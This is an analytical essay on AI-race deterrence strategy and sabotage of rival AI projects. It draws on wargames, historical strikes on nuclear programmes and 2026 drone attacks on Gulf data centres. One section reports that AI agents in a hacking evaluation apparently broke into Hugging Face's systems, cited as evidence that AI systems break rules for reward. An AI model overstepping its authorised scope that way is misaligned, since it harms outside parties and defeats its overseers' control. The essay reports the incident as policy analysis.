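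Countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons address a part of the commitment problem that hardened data centres don't. With a war cost of 0.2, a state attacks if it expects to be left with a share of 0.15, but not if better countermeasures raise that share to 0.25. It no longer has to trust its rival's restraint, because it can protect more of its position itself. Developing such countermeasures in time is difficult because nobody has yet built the weapons they must stop.

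Frelinger and Mueller say that Rideout is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it, so it could lower the risk of war without changing the risk of an AI accident. Mazarr's strategy has a similar weakness because both sides would keep investing and competing, although his resilience measures include research on AI alignment and control. A supporter of MAIM could reasonably object that neither strategy gives a state any way to stop a rival's dangerous project.

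Agreements that restrain both sides would fill that gap, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military systems to carry distinguishing marks or run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. The cartel could make some military uses of AI easier to recognise, but it wouldn't stop a civilian laboratory from approaching superintelligence.

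Contributors to the volume also disagree about whether a slower race would be more peaceful. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and easily miscalculate. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might shorten that period and give everyone a clearer idea of the risks. Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The commitment problem is another reason to doubt Kreps's proposal, because a faster race would also compress the shift in power into less time, and a state that saw this clearly might attack sooner.

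### What players do in simulated crises

No government has yet faced this decision with superintelligence at stake, so researchers have asked people to act it out. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, players represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and other key actors. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say that this concern has grown over time.

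The losing side launches these military attacks, as supporters of MAIM would expect, whereas Burdette and Demelash think an attack to preserve a monopoly is relatively more likely. The game can show that players find an attack by the losing side plausible, but "sometimes" gives no rate to compare with Burdette and Demelash's estimate. Players also suffer no real harm if the war they start is a disaster. Unlike in Intelligence Rising, the American and Chinese players in the tabletop exercises that David Abecassis described usually sabotaged each other secretly. Together, the two accounts suggest that a trailing player may try covert methods and still consider force, though neither shows how often a player moved from one to the other.

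RAND has run a larger series of exercises called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven reports 52 runs over about a year, with nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each exercise lasted two hours, so there were roughly 13 players at a time, drawn from government, research, technology and industry. According to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), each exercise presents a sudden crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign of how AI may develop, and the players discuss its implications with a simulated National Security Advisor.

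One scenario, Robot Insurgency, bears on accidental war because the players have to respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it, in which the players acted as the senior committee of the National Security Council and recommended what the American government should do. One of the main needs that emerged was the ability to establish who or what was behind the attack.

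The format is useful for finding out what advisers would want to know in the first hours of a crisis. It is much less useful for studying escalation, because all the players are on the American side and no independent Chinese team reacts to their decisions. A test of MAIM would need rival teams that could announce threats, hide their progress and misread each other. The organisers could run the same crisis with and without an announced red line and compare how often each version ended in an attack. They would also have to vary how quickly the AI improved, since Mazarr and his opponents disagree mainly about that.

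### When nobody knows who attacked

Misattribution is now a problem outside games too. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried it out. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the incident among their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

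About a week therefore passed between the end of the attack and the discovery of its likely source. Both companies could wait that long because neither expected to be destroyed in the meantime. A government that lost a training run during a confrontation with a rival might not feel able to wait. If the rival had threatened to sabotage such projects, it would be the obvious suspect. A threat of sabotage thus makes accidents more dangerous, even if the rival never acts on it.

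The incident also shows that an attack can come from another organisation's computers without anyone there having decided to launch it, a difficulty that earlier writing on sabotage mostly overlooks. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory, investigators in China could have correctly traced the intrusion to an American company but wrongly treated it as an act of American policy. The US government might not have known about the intrusion either, and its sincere denial would have sounded false.

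How sure a government should be before it retaliates depends on how harmful it would be to punish an innocent rival, compared with failing to answer a real attack. If punishing an innocent rival is four times as harmful, the government should be at least 80 per cent sure. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally harmful, 50 per cent is enough. A government that fears further attacks will see more harm in doing nothing, so it will act on weaker evidence. Mueller notes that a large physical strike would be obvious, whereas cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might remain covert. Secrecy protects a guilty state from punishment, but an innocent state that looks guilty could still be punished.

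A direct line between governments could allow time for an investigation. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Reuters, September 2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The word "incident" seems broad enough to cover AI agents that escape control and break into foreign systems, as well as failures that one side suspects the other of causing.

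Such a channel would be most useful for an early admission. A government that discovered its own companies' agents in a rival's network could say so before the rival found them, and help to shut them down. The channel would be less useful for denying an attack, since a guilty government would send the same denial. Computer logs or a joint examination of the affected machines would be more convincing, but they could also show the rival how the project works and where to attack it.

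## What attacks on nuclear programmes and data centres have achieved

No government has openly attacked a rival's AI project to stop it, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Those attacks were similarly meant to keep a rival from getting a technology the attacker feared.

### When states have attacked nuclear programmes

After Israel bombed a nuclear plant in Syria in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting every case since 1941 of a state attacking another's nuclear facilities. They also included all the known cases of a state seriously considering an attack but deciding against it. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) summarises the two studies they based on this record, one from 2010 on what leads states to attack and one from 2011 on whether the attacks worked.

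The second study covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Only two, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007, took place in peacetime, and most of the others were part of wars already under way. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counts only three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear facilities: the two Israeli raids and the Allied attacks on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War.

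States have considered attacking nuclear programmes more often than they have attacked them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes Egyptian plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967 and Indian plans in the 1980s to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but the United States did not respond positively.

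A history of violent conflict between two states makes an attack more likely, and so does an authoritarian government in the target state. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a country that was not a democracy, although several democracies built the bomb or considered it. Fuhrmann also expects attackers to weigh the chance of success and the likely downsides, but many of these factors made no clear difference in the statistical analysis. That may reflect the small number of attacks more than the way leaders think.

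An American attack on a Chinese AI project would fit this pattern better than a Chinese attack on an American one. China is authoritarian, and the two countries fought each other in Korea. But writers on MAIM often assume that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. The nearest precedent for an attack on a democracy's nuclear programme is Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Dimona, which missed its target.

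The wartime attacks did less to delay nuclear programmes than the peacetime ones. In 1991 the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, but many of the bombs missed, and some sites escaped because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were. Attackers could need several attempts even against a single known plant. British commandos failed to destroy the Norwegian plant in 1942, and hundreds of bombs set its production back by a few months in November 1943. In 1944 saboteurs had to sink the ferry carrying away the heavy water.

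### Osirak, 1981

Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that advocates of preventive strikes are wrong to rely heavily on Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq.

Israel tried covert methods against Iraq's nuclear programme before it turned to bombing. According to Reiter, it filed a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers, and in April 1979 its agents set off explosions in France that damaged two reactor cores meant for Iraq. Israeli agents may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the programme. None of this stopped the project, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger of the two reactors in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

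How much time Israel gained depends on how soon the reactor could have supplied a bomb. Reiter collected several estimates of the plutonium the reactor could have made each year. The last column shows how long it would have taken, at each rate, to make the roughly 5 kilograms needed for the most compact bomb design.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
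| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 1¼ years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

The attacker therefore had the most alarming estimate. All four figures assume that nobody would have noticed Iraq making plutonium. To make enough for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times while French technicians worked at the site. France could have cut off the fuel as soon as it found out. Critics of the inspections pointed out that Iraq kept inspectors away for a few months in 1980, claiming that an Iranian air raid had made the plant unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. Even so, the Iranian raid caused only minor damage and gave Iraq an excuse to reduce outside oversight.

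The Israeli raid changed the Iraqi programme more than the Iranian raid had. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The study describes the effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted in an article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. Reiter thinks Iraq's ambitions were more serious than that, because Saddam Hussein had publicly called the purchase of the French reactors a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

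They agree that the effort became much more determined. Saddam brought back a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison, and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's account, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures may be unreliable, because some of his evidence comes from former Iraqi scientists who contradict one another. Jafar also persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because inspectors who could see the ruined reactor would be less likely to suspect a hidden programme. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their facilities.

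A larger programme could make up for a harder route. If the new route needed five times as much work but had ten times as many people, and the extra people sped up the work in proportion, Iraq would have finished faster than by its route before the raid. The extra people probably sped up the work by less than that, and Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter calls the raid's most able defender, takes this as proof that it worked. He argues that Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium and could not solve the resulting problems in time. Reiter answers that Iraq would probably have had no bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because its scientists had not finished designing one. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium) and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by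 1993 or 1994.

Estimates of the delay therefore range from nothing substantial to 15 years, the figure given by the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak. There is stronger evidence that the attack reduced oversight. Foreign technicians and inspectors had watched the programme that Israel bombed, but they knew little about the one that replaced it.

### Syria and Iran

Israel's raid on Syria comes closest to a clear success. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Israel's prime minister had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected a severe political reaction, but few leaders condemned Israel after the raid. Syria bulldozed what remained, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. This was an easy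 case, because the main facility was at a single unfinished site and Syria depended on foreign help.

Iran has faced both covert sabotage and open attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010 and that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges fail at Iran's Natanz plant. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. If nothing else changed, that loss would stretch a year's work to about 13 months. Estimates of the actual delay range from almost none to about two years. Iran replaced the machines and later installed many more, and the sabotage did not lead to war.

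In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Early American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran fired missiles in return, then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where its most highly enriched uranium was.

Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote in 2012 that an attack on Iran would probably achieve less than the raids on Iraq and Syria, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have hidden others and had the skilled people to rebuild quickly. They also thought an attack was less likely than press reports suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. By 2025 that was no longer true, since the two countries had exchanged missile and air attacks in 2024.

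### The attack on China that the United States decided against

In the early 1960s, some American officials feared that China would soon have nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy seriously considered using force to prevent it. The options included small nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Officials decided against an attack, partly because they expected the military consequences to be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

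Kennedy worried that China's type of government and its ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. The US government expected a nuclear-armed China to be intolerable, but has lived with one for 60 years without the two countries going to war. One case can't show that holding back from an attack is generally safe. Leaders who feared that a rival's superintelligence would disarm or destroy them might think holding back was too risky.

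| Case | Target | Delay | Response | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor, not yet operating | Disputed: none to 15 years | A larger, secret programme | None with Israel at the time |
| Syria, 2007 | One unfinished reactor | No known rebuilding | Demolished the remains | None |
| Iran, Stuxnet | About 1,000 centrifuges | Disputed: almost none to two years | Replaced them and expanded | None |
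| Iran, June 2025 | Several nuclear sites | Early estimates: months to two years | Missiles, less access for inspectors | Yes |
| China, early 1960s | No attack | None | Tested a bomb in 1964 | None |

### Why the peaceful outcomes are weak evidence

Neither the strike on Osirak nor the one on al-Kibar immediately started a war between attacker and target, but two cases are too few to show that such strikes are safe. In the worked model, a threat of sabotage did more harm than good once a strike had more than about a 29 per cent chance of starting a war. If each raid had carried that much risk, there would still have been about an even chance that neither started a war.

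Attackers also choose cases in which they expect little retaliation. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, a think tank, points out that Iraq could do little to retaliate in 1981 because it was already at war with Iran. Iraq retaliated ten years later with the missiles that missed Dimona.

Governments tended to hold back when war looked more likely. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann thinks the strike might well have led to war with Pakistan. The United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994 but did not. Reiter quotes an American general who expected a raid like the one on Osirak to bring a North Korean invasion of the South. The most dangerous cases in the record are therefore attacks that never took place.

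### Whether a threat alone has stopped a programme

It is hard to find a programme that ended because of a threat alone. William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, later wrote that the United States was prepared that year "to risk a war" over North Korea's programme. The crisis ended when North Korea agreed to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the United States and its allies agreed to supply reactors for electricity. The threat may have helped, but North Korea was also promised something in return. The agreement did not last, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

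Iran may be another example. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had halted its weapons programme in 2003, the year the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq. Fear of being invaded next is a plausible reason, but Iran continued to enrich uranium, which also worried its rivals. Braut-Hegghammer notes that Iran, Iraq and Libya all at some point offered to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States, which she takes as an argument for negotiation. A supporter of threats could reply that they made these offers partly because they feared attack.

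The United States has also used force to support inspections, which is close to the role Hendrycks and Khoja give threats of sabotage. In January 1993 it fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for not fully complying with United Nations inspectors. The strike considerably damaged Iraq's work on one method of enrichment. But the inspectors were there because Iraq had lost a war, and in 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again.

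The datasets can't show how often the threat of attack dissuades governments from starting nuclear programmes, because they record only attacks and plans to attack. A government that never starts a programme for fear of being attacked looks the same in the data as one that never wanted the bomb. Suppose that 20 governments want a bomb, and the threat of attack dissuades 12 of them. Researchers would find eight programmes that the threat had failed to prevent and none that it had prevented, although it had worked 60 per cent of the time. Researchers could just as easily overestimate the threat's effect by crediting it when a government gave up because of the expense or because an ally had promised to protect it.

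Comparing programmes that were attacked with those that were not is also misleading. The Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* describes a study of 219 cases in which observers thought a state was approaching a nuclear weapon. In peacetime, preventive attacks were more common when a programme was estimated to be nearly complete. A state that builds a bomb soon after an attack may therefore do so because it was already close, not because the attack spurred it on.

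Braut-Hegghammer says, however, that states have attacked rivals suspected of working towards a weapon rather than rivals about to get one. The two findings are compatible if attackers overestimate how close their rivals are, as Israel may have done with Osirak.

### Data centres in the Gulf war of 2026

At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* calls the strike in the UAE the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre.

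The Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres and interrupted their power supply, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. About a dozen core cloud services failed, and some banks had trouble. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that the disruption was local and limited. Amazon designs its services so that other data centres can take over when one fails, although losing several in the same area may leave too little capacity. Its security measures, such as guards and fences, are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop a drone.

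The repairs have taken much longer than the first reports suggested. In the week of the strikes, Amazon said it was making progress at the sites in the UAE. In September, The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that one site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline after more than six months, with no date for finishing the work. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers had lost data permanently.

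Nothing in these reports suggests that Iran was trying to stop an AI project. The sites provided cloud computing to banks and other businesses. The strikes are also weak evidence about whether attacking a data centre would start a war, because the war had already begun.

The drone attacks on Amazon's data centres are better evidence of what a physical attack can do. A few drones put large computing sites out of action for longer than the six-month delay that Delaney uses in his estimate of whether MAIM would work. But the work done at those sites was not necessarily delayed as long, because Amazon's customers could move much of it elsewhere. An AI training run would be harder to move if it needed most of the chips at one enormous site and no other site had enough to spare.

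AI projects in the region have suffered anyway. The UAE had planned a data-centre complex that would use 5 gigawatts of power, with OpenAI as its first tenant, but The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease. The newspaper put the cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so the whole complex would place at least $250 billion of equipment and buildings within 200 miles of Iran. AI data centres also tend to be much larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets.

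Emirati officials have responded by discussing underground data centres and defences against drones. Iraq also made its facilities harder to find and destroy after the attack on its Osirak reactor. MAIM requires states to leave their AI projects exposed to attack, and few owners are likely to accept that once somebody has bombed a data centre.

### Theft from AI developers

The known state operations against AI developers look more like espionage than sabotage. In 2024, OpenAI reported that a group probably based in China had emailed malicious software to its employees, and that its defences had stopped the emails. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state sabotaging a rival's training run. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is not such a case, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out.

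The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no sabotage has taken place, because saboteurs hide what they do and a company that discovers sabotage may not want its customers to know. Successful theft would show that an intruder could reach a developer's systems, but not that the intruder could do damage that the developer failed to notice or couldn't repair.

### Where the comparison with nuclear programmes breaks down

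Most of the states whose nuclear programmes were attacked were weaker than their attackers, and almost none had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking Soviet nuclear facilities in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's in 1969, but neither did. A strike on an American or Chinese AI project would hit a country that could respond with nuclear weapons.

The leading AI states' programmes are also more advanced than the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria were. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that an attack may persuade a state with little nuclear infrastructure to give up, may have mixed results against a state halfway to a bomb, and may lead a state that has mastered the whole process to speed up. The United States and China have the researchers, companies and money to rebuild an AI project, so on her reasoning an attack might make them more determined to finish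 it.

The peacetime raids worked best against one main facility that the target could not easily replace. The largest AI data centres are also few, fixed and hard to hide, but a project might move to a country's many smaller ones. Foreign suppliers also affect how easily a target can recover. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid on Osirak, and a country that lost its AI chips might be unable to buy more. That would be a more serious problem for China than for the United States, because China depends on foreign technology for the most advanced chips.

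Bombing a reactor destroys years of construction, whereas a developer can keep copies of an AI model's code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) in several places. An attack on a data centre would then delay further training but leave the existing model intact. This depends on having copies stored out of danger, and some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf had no safe copies of their data. Nuclear programmes could also keep part of their work after an attack, as Iraq's scientists still had their knowledge when they lost their reactor.

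Delay may also matter more in an AI race. Two years is short in a nuclear programme that lasts decades, but a delay of that length could decide which state builds superintelligence first.

The nuclear cases provide no direct evidence about the risk of a shared catastrophe, because the attackers feared what an enemy would do with a bomb, not that the enemy would lose control of it. When Iraq hid its programme, the added danger fell mainly on its enemies. An AI project that hid after an attack, with fewer outsiders checking its work and more pressure to finish quickly, could increase the danger to every country, including the attacker.
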